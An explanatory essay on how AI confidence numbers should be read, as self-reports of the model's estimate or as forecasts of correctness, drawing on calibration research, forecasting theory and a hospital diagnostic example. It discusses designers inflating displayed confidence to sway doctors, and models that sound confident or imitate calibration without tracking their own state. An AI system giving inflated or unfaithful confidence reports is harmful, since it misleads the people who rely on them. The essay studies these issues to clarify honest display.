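# AI confidence displays: reports of the model's own estimate or forecasts that the answer is right

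## One number, two meanings

A confidence display is a number that an AI system shows beside an answer to indicate how much to trust it. It may be a percentage, a probability between 0 and 1, or a score out of 100. Doctors see such numbers in software that reads chest X-rays, and anyone can get one from a chatbot by asking how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six language models released in 2024 or 2025 the same 2,000 medical exam questions, then asked each model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

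A rating of 90 could mean that the model gives its answer a 90% chance of being right, or that the answer actually has a 90% chance of being right. These numbers are the same if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but for most models they differ. A designer who wants to display confidence honestly therefore has to know which one the rating is meant to be.

### From the model to the screen

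A confidence display starts with the model's internal estimate, the probability the model gives to its answer. Researchers can measure this estimate in several ways, such as sampling the model's answer many times and counting how often the samples agree. The designer may then adjust the number before displaying it with a label or explanation to a user, who reads it and acts.

Users never see how designers convert a model's raw score into the displayed number. *Chester* (2019) describes a chest X-ray tool that runs in a web browser. Its neural network produces a raw score for each disease. The designers looked for the best cutoff on that score, meaning the point with the largest gap between the share of sick patients caught and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. They then rescaled the scores linearly on each side of the cutoff, so that the cutoff itself corresponds to a disease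 probability of 50%. If the best cutoff is a raw score of 0.10, then 0.10 becomes 0.50, 0.05 becomes 0.25 and 0.55 becomes 0.75. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), a software library of X-ray models, applies the same formula. The stated purpose is "a nice calibrated probability output" that lets programmers get a yes or no by checking whether the number exceeds 0.5.

The designers wanted a tidy threshold and didn't set out to deceive anyone, but the 50% is neither the network's raw score, which was 0.10, nor the share of such patients who are sick. At a cutoff chosen this way, a patient with exactly that score is (if the scores vary smoothly) no more typical of the sick than of the healthy, so the score leaves the chance of disease at the base rate. If one X-ray in twenty in the test set shows pneumonia, the patient at "50%" has about a 5% chance of having it.

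### Calibration

Those X-ray projects use the word "calibrate" loosely. The strict sense comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated, in the definition that the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave in 1982, if rain falls in the long run on 30% of the days to which the forecaster assigns a 30% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. For an AI system, replace rain with a right answer:

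P(answer is right | displayed confidence = c) = c, for every value of c that the system displays.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer marked 70% is either right or wrong, and it takes a few hundred such answers to see whether about 70% of them are right.

Researchers often measure this mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Boie and colleagues found errors ranging from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o, or roughly 6 to 13 percentage points. Accuracy was a poor predictor of calibration. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest share of right answers, 90.4%, but came fifth of six on calibration because it was overconfident. Averaged over the models, the error also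 varied by medical specialty, from 0.041 in the best to 0.141 in the worst.

Averages like these don't show how far off the high numbers can be, and people act on the high numbers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model that its developers had trained to forecast news events. The model's stated confidence was close to how often it was right when that confidence was below 0.5, but much too high above that. Forecasts stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time, and forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time.

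Good calibration doesn't make a number useful by itself. As Dawid pointed out, a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to the cases that turn out positive. Sarfati and colleagues explain the usual measure of discrimination as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Because only the order of the numbers matters, a designer who shifts the whole scale up or down without changing the order changes the calibration but not the discrimination.

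### The two readings, and a diagnostic assistant

A reader can take the displayed number as a report of the model's internal estimate (the **self-report reading**) or as a forecast of how likely the answer is to be right (the **forecast reading**).

Suppose a diagnostic assistant suggests "pneumonia" for a patient, with an internal estimate of 0.90. According to hospital records, the assistant's past answers with that estimate were right 70% of the time. Assume that the new patient is like the earlier ones, so that 70% is a fair figure for the chance that this answer is right. (Defining the chance that a single answer is right is harder than this assumption suggests.) The designer knows all this and is choosing between three numbers to display.

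| Number shown | What the designer did | Self-report reading | Forecast reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Left the estimate untouched | True | False, 20 points too high |
| 0.70 | Corrected it toward accuracy | False, 20 points too low | True |
| 0.97 | Raised it so that doctors act on it | False, 7 points too high | False, 27 points too high |

The assistant will misdiagnose about thirty of the next hundred such patients, whichever number is on the screen. A doctor who takes the number as a forecast will expect thirty wrong diagnoses if it is 0.70, ten if it is 0.90, and three if it is 0.97.

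The raised number, 0.97, is false on both readings. As a report of the model's internal estimate, though, it is off by 7 points, while the well-meant 0.70 is off by 20. If the self-report reading is right, the designer who raises the number to influence doctors misstates the estimate less than the designer who corrects it from the hospital's records.

Language model researchers already treat the two kinds of match as separate goals. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measure faithful calibration, which is how closely the decisiveness of a model's wording fits the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is right. They found that calibration methods aimed at accuracy can make this fit worse. The example shows one way that could happen, since moving from 0.90 to 0.70 closes one gap but opens the other. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect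 Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) make the same distinction for phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely". They tie each phrase to the model's confidence when it uses the phrase, not to how often the accompanying claim is correct.

People who write explanations for users are less careful about this distinction. In its clinician experiment, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) introduced a decision support tool with a practice example about objects in a photograph. The instructions first describe the score as how likely it is that the image contains a car, which is forecast language. A few lines later, they describe the same score in the language of self-report, saying that 50 or more suggests "the tool believes that object is present".

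### Murphy's three kinds of good forecast

Weather forecasters faced this problem well before AI designers did. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is the match between the published forecast and the forecaster's private judgment. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and what happens. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecasts to make decisions.

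A display should be consistent if it is read as a self-report and have good quality if it is read as a forecast. In the hospital case, 0.90 is the consistent number and 0.70 has better quality. Designers who go beyond both numbers usually do so for value, the third kind, as the designer does with 0.97.

A forecast's value can differ from its quality. *Forecast verification*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, gives several examples. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is excellent in quality but has almost no value. A computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in slightly the wrong places scores badly but may still be very useful to the person writing the public forecast. The example closest to the hospital case is fog at airports, where a missed event is so serious that, according to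 the guide, deliberately forecasting fog too often may be justified despite the false alarms. A designer could defend 0.97 in the same way if untreated pneumonia is worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) fitted a function that raises the displayed confidence to improve people's final answers, and they concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user".

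Forecasters call a break in consistency "hedging". *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) defines it as giving a forecast that differs from the forecaster's judgment, and most people in the field take it as obvious that hedging is bad. By that definition, 0.70 and 0.97 are both hedges, regardless of motive and even though one of them is right about the patients.

This seems harsh on 0.70, and forecasting practice is divided on it. Dawid mentions a common suggestion for dealing with a badly calibrated forecaster: if it rains on only 20% of the days when the forecaster quotes 30%, the person using the forecast should read "30" as 20. Nobody objects to that. But when a forecaster privately thinks 30% and quotes something else to get a better calibration record, Dawid uses the word "cheat", though he puts it in quotation marks. The arithmetic can be identical in both cases, but they differ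 in who does it and in whether the published number is still taken for the forecaster's own opinion.

Murphy's scheme needs one adjustment before it fits an AI system. His forecaster is a single person who both holds the judgment and publishes the number. Brooks and Doswell noted in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (1996) that consistency is therefore the only kind of goodness entirely under the forecaster's control, and the hardest for anyone else to check. They measured the quality of 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City in detail, but could not assess consistency because they did not know what the forecasters had privately thought. With the diagnostic assistant, the model produces the estimate and the designer decides what to publish, so it is hard to say who the speaker is. Researchers can at least try to measure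 the model's internal estimate, which puts them in a somewhat better position than Brooks and Doswell.

### False, insincere, misleading

People who object to a shifted confidence number may have any of three complaints. The first is that the number is false, because it misstates what it is meant to report. The second is that the speaker is insincere, because it expresses a state of mind it doesn't have. The third is that the number misleads the user into a wrong belief.

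A display can be false, misleading or insincere without being the other two. If the self-report reading is correct and the designer shows the unaltered 0.90, the number is true, but a doctor who relies on it as a guide to the diagnosis will expect one error in ten and get three. If every doctor on the ward knows the display runs 27 points high and subtracts them, 0.97 is false on both readings but misleads nobody. A designer who privately believes the assistant is nearly always right could also choose 0.70 without checking the hospital's records, just to satisfy the lawyers. On the forecast reading, that number is true, but the designer is insincere in showing it.

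The main question is whether a displayed 0.70 is false. Part of the answer is whether the number is a statement about the model or about the patient's diagnosis, and the other two complaints depend on that part too. Without it, we can't tell which state of mind the number expresses, so we can't call the designer insincere. We also can't tell what the doctor was entitled to take the number to mean, so we can't blame the display for the doctor's wrong belief.

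## The number as a report of the model's own estimate

On the self-report reading, "90% confident" is true if the model's internal estimate is 0.90, whether or not the answer is right. In the hospital example, a display of 0.90 is true even for patients the assistant misdiagnoses, because it reports only the model's estimate, not whether they have pneumonia.

Whereas calibration is measured over many answers, a self-report can therefore be checked for a single answer, using only the model's estimate for that answer. In some systems that estimate is easy to find. The network inside *Chester*, the chest X-ray tool, has a single output for each disease, so "the network's score" can only mean that output. The estimate is harder to identify in language models, because they write text and researchers have at least five ways of getting a probability out of them.

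### Five ways to measure the estimate

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question of who directed *Fight Club* as its example. Each of the five measures gives a different number for a model's confidence in the answer, David Fincher.

**Token probability.** A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, picking one, adding it to the text and starting again. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "David" 0.90 and then gives "Fincher" 0.95, the answer "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.855. Long answers have small products, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.92 here. Token probability depends on wording, which is a weakness. A model that is certain the answer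 is Fincher might still split its probability between "David Fincher", "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher". Lin, Hilton and Evans objected in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) that token probabilities capture uncertainty about how to express a claim, which is different from uncertainty about the claim.

**Probability of "True".** The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and measures the probability of the token "True". This avoids most of the problem of probability being split among different wordings of the same answer, though a model may still split it among "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes adding up the probabilities of the common variants.

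Sample agreement estimates a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names Fincher in 95 of 100 attempts is about 95% confident. One that names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times is about 40% confident in Fincher. In practice, researchers use ten or twenty attempts and have a second model judge which answers conflict, so "Fincher" and "David Fincher" count as the same answer. This method measures how stable the answer is, so a model that consistently repeats a popular misconception gets a high confidence score.

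To measure stated confidence, the researcher asks the model "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and takes the reply, say 75%, at face value. Boie and colleagues did this with their medical exam questions.

A researcher can get a confidence number from a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a statement. The researcher trains a small separate model, called a probe, on these activations. Keeling and Street cite studies in which probes predicted better than chance whether a statement was true. But the researcher needs statements already marked true or false to train the probe, so its output depends partly on knowledge from outside the model, and one could just as well call it a forecast.

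These measures can disagree. A model could name Fincher in 95 of 100 attempts, give "True" a probability of 0.75 and state a confidence of 99%. A display of "95% confident" would then be a true report of only the first measure.

### How far apart the measures are

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) isolated the disagreement between stated confidence and token probability. Kim and Kang asked five open language models for a best guess and the probability that it was right, on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different pieces of text. The average was 0.149 when only the question came before the answer, and 0.732 when the prompt that had originally produced the answer came before it.

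A designer can't fix this by rescaling the scores, because the change of context also reordered the answers. When only the question came before the answer, a right answer had a higher token score than a wrong one 57% of the time, close to chance. With the original prompt in front, that rose to 76%. The token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with only the question, and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. Kim and Kang found the same kind of shift in larger models, and traced most of it to the instruction in the prompt.

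Part of a high token score under the original prompt reflects only that the model chose the answer. Kim and Kang compared two answers to each question from the same model, one written under the original prompt and one under a plainer instruction. In the bare context, the two had almost the same token score, with an average difference of 0.008. Under the original prompt, the answer written there scored 0.187 higher. This isn't surprising, since the model wrote that answer by picking the likeliest tokens at each step. The score under the original prompt could still be treated as the real estimate, because the number on the screen accompanies an answer produced there. The estimate would then be a property of the model together with its prompt, which is acceptable for a display, but it would still be partly a result of the model having chosen the answer.

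Stated confidence can be much higher than token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two for the same answers on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right. Their average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probability and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when researchers simply ask small language models for a percentage, the models give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. According to the paper, the network contains better information that fails to reach the output. It cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found one direction in a model's activations that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. The two directions are at right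 angles, so moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. Someone reading the estimate directly from the activations would therefore still have to choose between the two signals.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Using any of the five measures seems to assume that the model has some degree of confidence. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. Keeling and Street ask what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models, whether the models have them, and whether the usual measures would detect them.

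Keeling and Street conclude that researchers generally mean it literally when they say a model is confident. "The model is 95% confident that Fincher directed Fight Club" can't be shorthand for a claim about which token comes next, because it is about a film. It could be shorthand for a useful number that engineers have drawn out of the model. Keeling and Street call this *eliciting* a probability, as opposed to *measuring* a credence. Eliciting is enough for an engineer who only wants users to discount weak answers, because any well-calibrated signal will do and it needn't correspond to anything the model believes.

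Keeling and Street reject the shorthand interpretation because the researchers' stated goal is honesty, including about the model's internal state. They cite Lin, Hilton and Evans, who point out that a model could be calibrated by "simply imitating a calibrated individual" without sharing that person's beliefs. Suppose a chatbot has learned from its training text both the diagnoses a careful radiologist would give and how sure the radiologist would sound. Its numbers could be excellent forecasts but would be false as self-reports, because they would convey the radiologist's confidence rather than its own.

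Models may not have credences to report. Keeling and Street use the word for a real mental state that helps explain behaviour, while economists often use it more loosely, for a number they infer from someone's choices. A model's own testimony is weak evidence that it has such a mental state, because training teaches models to write like people, who have credences. Models' abilities are slightly better evidence. GPT-4 could move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the layout. It may have had degrees of belief about where things were, or it may have learned statistical patterns in language that were good enough for the task.

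Probes show that information about truth is present in the network, but the network could hold it in some state other than belief. In Keeling and Street's example, a probe would also succeed if the model had desires about the facts that happened to be stronger for true statements. A network might also represent statements as true or false without assigning them a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

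If a confidence display is meant to report the model's credence and the model has none, then every "90% confident" is false. The simplest way to avoid this is to use the number to report the model's behaviour instead, such as how often it would repeat its answer. Such a report can be true even if the model has no mental states.

### Settings that change the answer

Behaviour has its own complications, because the user or designer controls some of it. When a model turns its raw scores into token probabilities, it uses a setting called temperature:

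p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the raw score of token k, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high one narrows them. For example, if each name is one token and the model names Fincher 40% of the time, Coppola 35% and Tarantino 25% at a temperature of 1, then the same network names Fincher 46% of the time at 0.5 and 79% of the time at 0.1.

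Sampling rules have the same effect. Under "top-p" sampling, the program picks only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p set to 0.3, Fincher, at 40%, is the only token in the set, so the model names Fincher every time. A display based on agreement between these samples would show 100%.

Keeling and Street suggest removing the distortion by sampling at the temperature used in training (typically 1) and setting p to 1 so that no token drops out. They add that nobody has yet explained why the resulting percentage should match a credence, though they leave open that someone might.

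They are more pessimistic about reading a credence from the probability of "Yes" or "True". Suppose a researcher asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives 70% to "Yes", 12% to "probably", 8% to "No" and 10% to stray tokens. The probability of "Yes" alone is 0.70, but this ignores synonyms like "sure" and "absolutely". Even with synonyms included, "yes" and "no" don't sum to 1, because some probability falls on irrelevant tokens. Dividing "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" fixes the sum and gives 0.90. But this leaves out "probably", which also answers the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one degree of belief. Rewording the question changes the probabilities again.

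So a single reply can yield 0.70 or 0.90, depending on which tokens the researcher counts. The same gap separated the honest self-report from the corrected number in the hospital.

### Scoring a self-report

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, adopt the self-report reading as a goal for language models and use agreement among sampled answers as the internal estimate. They argue that even well-calibrated models lack the discrimination to separate their right answers reliably from their wrong ones, so they want models to keep answering and convey whatever uncertainty they have. They take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if someone asked again.

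Their score has two ingredients. The model's confidence in an assertion is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. The assertion's *decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give it on the basis of the wording alone, which researchers estimate with a second language model. For a response with N assertions:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model writes "David Fincher directed Fight Club, possibly in 1998". In twenty further attempts it names Fincher every time, and twelve of the twenty are consistent with 1998, so its confidence is 1.0 in the director and 0.60 in the year. If readers take the flat statement as 1.0 and "possibly" as 0.50, the gaps are 0 and 0.10, which average 0.05, and the response scores 0.95. Without "possibly", the gap for the year would be 0.40 and the score would fall to 0.80. Neither score depends on the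 film's actual release year, 1999.

A percentage display has no wording to interpret, and for a single answer the formula becomes 1 minus the gap between the displayed number and the internal estimate. In the hospital example, the unchanged 0.90 scores 1.00, the raised 0.97 scores 0.93, and the corrected 0.70 scores 0.80.

A plain average over many responses can be too high, because a model that nearly always repeats itself would score well by sounding certain about everything. Researchers therefore sort the responses into ten groups by the model's confidence, average the scores within each group, and then average the groups. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest group, 0.95 in the highest, and 0.5 overall. A score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, and 1 means a perfect match. Yona and colleagues found that leading models typically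 score 0.5 to 0.7.

### Attempts to raise the score

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, all of them averaged about 0.5 or lower, and many wrote in a fully decisive tone even when their answers varied from one attempt to the next. Asking them to hedge when unsure helped somewhat. *MetaFaith*, the method the paper is named after, uses more detailed instructions, written by a strong language model. They tell the target model that it is very good at sensing its own uncertainty, and they list sample hedging phrases with the probabilities they suggest. The designer puts these instructions in front of every question.

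On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to hedge and 0.75 with this method. The method improved scores by up to 61% across models and question sets, and human judges preferred its responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

A control experiment in the same paper makes the result harder to interpret. When the researchers kept the hedging phrases but removed the description of a self-aware model, GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.69. About two thirds of the gain came from teaching the model how to hedge, and a smaller share came from the language about looking inward.

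Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to do this instead of instructing them to. They took thousands of PopQA questions, drew ten answers to each from the model, and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one. They then rewrote each answer to include a phrase that matched the level of agreement, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90, and trained the model on the results. They didn't need to know the right answers.

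The scores of three models rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model's gains carried over to two other sets of questions, but its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The phrases can sound odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did.

In the version most relevant to a confidence display, Eikema and colleagues attached a small component to the model and trained it to predict sample agreement directly as a number from the question and answer. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, the best of their variants, although none of its 932 predictions there exceeded 0.80. The underlying model answered only about a quarter of the PopQA questions correctly. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model can still be confidently wrong, and leave accuracy to other kinds of training.

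All of this work interprets hedging phrases as human readers would. But a model might use "perhaps" consistently in its own way, and a reader who learned that usage could then recover the model's estimate. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each model, they computed the average sample agreement of the sentences containing each phrase, then checked how well that average held on other questions.

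A phrase's usual confidence differed from the actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average on new questions from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set. Most of the phrases also stood for nearly the same level of confidence. The ranking of a model's phrases seemed stable, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings from different sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences.

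They also tried instructions in the style of *MetaFaith*. In the four models they checked, the phrases ended up closer together. Scores for human readers improved, but the models' private scale did not become more finely graded, which suggests that the instructions mostly change the style of the writing.

### Is an internal standard easier to meet?

Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is achievable in principle, whereas eliminating errors may not be, because a model may lack the information it needs to match the outside world. To be faithful, a model only has to detect its own confidence and express it. If that confidence is 0.6, the model doesn't need to know whether 0.6 is a good guide to the truth. They call this "a fully observable, closed-loop problem".

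The argument is even stronger for confidence displays, because a designer doesn't have to teach the model to describe itself. A program can ask the question twenty times in the background, count the answers that agree, and display the percentage. If twelve agree, "60%" is by construction a true report of sample agreement. This requires twenty extra answers for each question and some way of judging which answers agree.

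But this solution works only after sample agreement has been chosen as the estimate. Liu and colleagues report faithfulness on PopQA when another measure replaces it. The models in this table answered without being told to hedge.

| Model | Sample agreement | Probability of "True" | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
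| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The wording of Llama's answers seems weakly related to its confidence when confidence is measured by sample agreement, and badly at odds with it when measured by the probability of "True". Liu and colleagues say they chose sample agreement because it has good support in the literature and because the other measures fit the models' wording poorly in early experiments. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a working measure, but they can't show that sample agreement is the model's own estimate, because fit with the wording was part of what the study set out to measure.

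Their better reason for setting stated confidence aside is that it is already an outward expression. If the internal estimate is defined as whatever number the model states, then a display that copies that number can never be false, even when a small model answers 99% to everything, and so it would give the user no information.

The imitation problem also applies to faithfulness. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn shortcuts, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, without sensing its own state. Lin, Hilton and Evans raised the same objection about calibration. A model's answers vary most on obscure questions, so the shortcut would earn a good score. The program that counts twenty answers avoids this problem because it measures the model's behaviour directly and doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself.

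People can disagree about which model's estimate a display reports. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and be helpful. According to Yona and colleagues, growing evidence suggests that the early version has a well-calibrated sense of its uncertainty and that the later training degrades it, leaving the released model more confident. They suggest that the early version often best captures what the model knows. If the released model's estimate is 0.95 and the early version's would have been 0.70, a display of 0.95 is faithful only to the released model.

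Whether a hospital display is a true self-report depends on how the model's estimate is measured. Suppose the assistant's 0.90 was its stated confidence, but it diagnoses pneumonia in fourteen of twenty runs on the same patient, a sample agreement of 0.70. A display of 0.70 is then false as a report of stated confidence but true as a report of sample agreement. The designer who chose 0.70 because of the hospital's records would have given a true self-report by coincidence. A less scrupulous designer could measure the estimate in five ways and display whichever number looked best, and it would still be a true report of one of those measures.

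The display can rule this out by naming its measure, as in "the assistant gave this diagnosis in 14 of 20 attempts". Anyone with access to the system can check that sentence, and it is true or false regardless of whether the assistant has credences. The wording also makes clear that the number, read as a self-report, is little help to a doctor trying to find out whether the patient has pneumonia, because it only measures how often the assistant gives the same diagnosis.

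## The number as a forecast that the answer is right

On the forecast reading, a 70% displayed with a diagnosis of pneumonia is the chance that the diagnosis is right. It is therefore about the patient, as a doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics would want. But 70% looks too low if the patient has pneumonia and much too high if the patient doesn't, so no state of the patient's lungs seems to match it.

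The same difficulty arises in ordinary talk about chances. In *Probability in Philosophy of Language*, Swanson imagines telling Alice that there is a 4% chance that Bob won a fair raffle in which he held four of the hundred tickets. The speaker knows that the raffle was deterministic, so the objective chance that Bob won is 0 or 1. Swanson suggests that the speaker is giving something like an estimate of the truth value of "Bob won", with 1 for true and 0 for false. There is arguably "no way the world could be" that would make such an estimate true or false.

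When the doctor reads the screen, the patient already has pneumonia or doesn't, so the real chance of pneumonia is 0 or 1. If a display were true only when it matched that chance, 70% and every other number in between would be false. Even dice may not have real chances for a forecast to match. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that the 1/8 for each face of an eight-sided die comes from ignoring everything about the throw except the die's symmetry. Someone who used more information about the throw could predict it better, as Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon did in the 1960s with a device that predicted roulette.

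That leaves three ways to interpret a displayed confidence of 70%. We can count how often answers marked 70% are right, measure how close the number came to the truth, or deny that the number describes anything.

### Counting how often such answers are right

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) quotes how the UK Met Office used to explain its forecasts to the public. An 80% chance of rain meant rain on about 80% of days "when the weather conditions are like tomorrow's", and a dry day did not make the forecast wrong. The philosopher van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, agrees that one day's weather can't make a forecast of 0.8 correct or incorrect. He looks at a year of forecasts and gives calibration the role that truth plays for other kinds of theory.

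Swanson's puzzle does not cover this use of probability, because he sets aside cases in which people use probabilities as shorthand for relative frequencies. On the frequency account, a confidence display is one of those cases, and a displayed 70% is true if about 70% of the answers marked 70% are right. The 0.90 in the hospital example is therefore false, even for a patient who does have pneumonia.

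Suppose a forecaster sorts each day into exactly one class, such as days with falling pressure and a west wind, and announces the frequency of rain in that class. Van Fraassen proves that if the sorting and the frequencies are right for the days in question, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The days marked 70% make up one or more whole classes, and it rains on 70% of the days in each class, so it rains on 70% of those days overall.

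Very small groups cause trouble on this account. In *Accuracy Uncomposed*, Levinstein imagines a person who gives a probability of 0.9 to rain on Monday and 0.9 to rain on Tuesday, and has no other opinions. The share of those two forecasts that come true can only be zero, a half or one, so 0.9 can't be exactly calibrated. He also imagines 1,000 daily forecasts, all very close to 0.6 but no two the same, in a period when it rains on 60% of days. Each group contains a single day, so none of the forecasts matches the frequency in its own group, even though all of them are close to the overall frequency. An AI display with four decimal places would have the same problem, and rounding its numbers to the nearest 10% could turn false displays into true ones.

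Höltgen's looser definition avoids this. Predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that happen:

Σ p_i = Σ y_i

Here p_i is the prediction for event i, and y_i is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 1,000 forecasts near 0.6 add up to about 600, and it rained on 600 days. In the hospital, 100 displays of 0.90 add up to 90, but only 70 of the diagnoses are right. The result still depends on which group someone counts. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) shows that any predictor that makes mistakes is miscalibrated in some group.

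The hospital's records cover past patients, but the display is about a new one. Höltgen calculates how often such a record could mislead. If a system's predictions are 20 points too high on average across a whole population, at most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 cases would show an error below 5 points. For samples of 500, at most 0.4% would. A good record over several hundred patients is therefore decent evidence about the next ones, provided they come from the same population. A hospital that starts admitting much older patients can't rely on its earlier record.

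### Measuring how close the number came

In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce distinguishes estimates from guesses. A guess is either right or wrong, with no credit for a near miss, while an estimate is better the closer it is to the actual value. For the claim that the top card of a shuffled deck is a spade, 1/4 is a good estimate of the truth value, but it would make no sense as a guess because the truth value can only be 0 or 1. Joyce argues that we should judge degrees of belief as estimates. If we treat confidence displays the same way, 70% is neither true nor false, and we should judge it by how close it is to the truth value, just as we would judge an estimate of 500 sweets for a jar of 512.

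A scoring rule turns closeness into a number. The best known is the Brier score, which takes the squared distance between the displayed confidence c and the truth value:

penalty = (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and c² if it is wrong

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern figure. Low scores are good. For a hundred hospital patients, seventy of whom have the pneumonia that the assistant diagnosed, the scores are:

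| Displayed confidence | Penalty if the diagnosis is right | Penalty if it is wrong | Average over the hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The display of 0.70 is better on average, although 0.90 is closer to the truth for seventy of the hundred patients. The other thirty cost it the comparison, because squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. When a share p of the answers is right, the average penalty is

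p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first part of the penalty doesn't depend on the displayed number. The second is the squared gap between the displayed number, c, and the share of right answers, p. If 70% of answers are right, this gap adds 0.04 for a display of 0.90 and nothing for 0.70, so the penalty is lowest when c equals p. Economists call a rule with this property strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% expects the best score from announcing 70%. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to announce anything other than what they thought.

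Other measures of closeness can reverse this ranking. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, without squaring, the uncorrected 0.90 averages 0.34 and the corrected 0.70 averages 0.42, so the uncorrected number scores better. A display of 100% scores better still, at 0.30. Joyce argues against the plain distance because it undermines reasonable beliefs. A person who thinks a die is fair is 5/6 confident, for each face, that it won't come up. Under the plain distance, that person should expect to become more accurate by being certain of all six claims, even though one face must come up.

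Levinstein replies that philosophers who want accuracy to be the foundation still need to explain why squared distance is legitimate and plain distance isn't, since both are standard measures. But someone choosing a display doesn't have to settle that question. A rule that favours replacing every 70% with 100% would discard the information the doctor is looking for, which seems a good enough reason not to use it.

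The accuracy account is harder to apply to one patient. Once the doctors know that the patient has pneumonia, 0.90 is more accurate than 0.70, with a penalty of 0.01 against 0.09. The only remaining criticism of the display is that 0.90 had a worse expected penalty beforehand, and calculating that requires the 70% frequency from the hospital's records.

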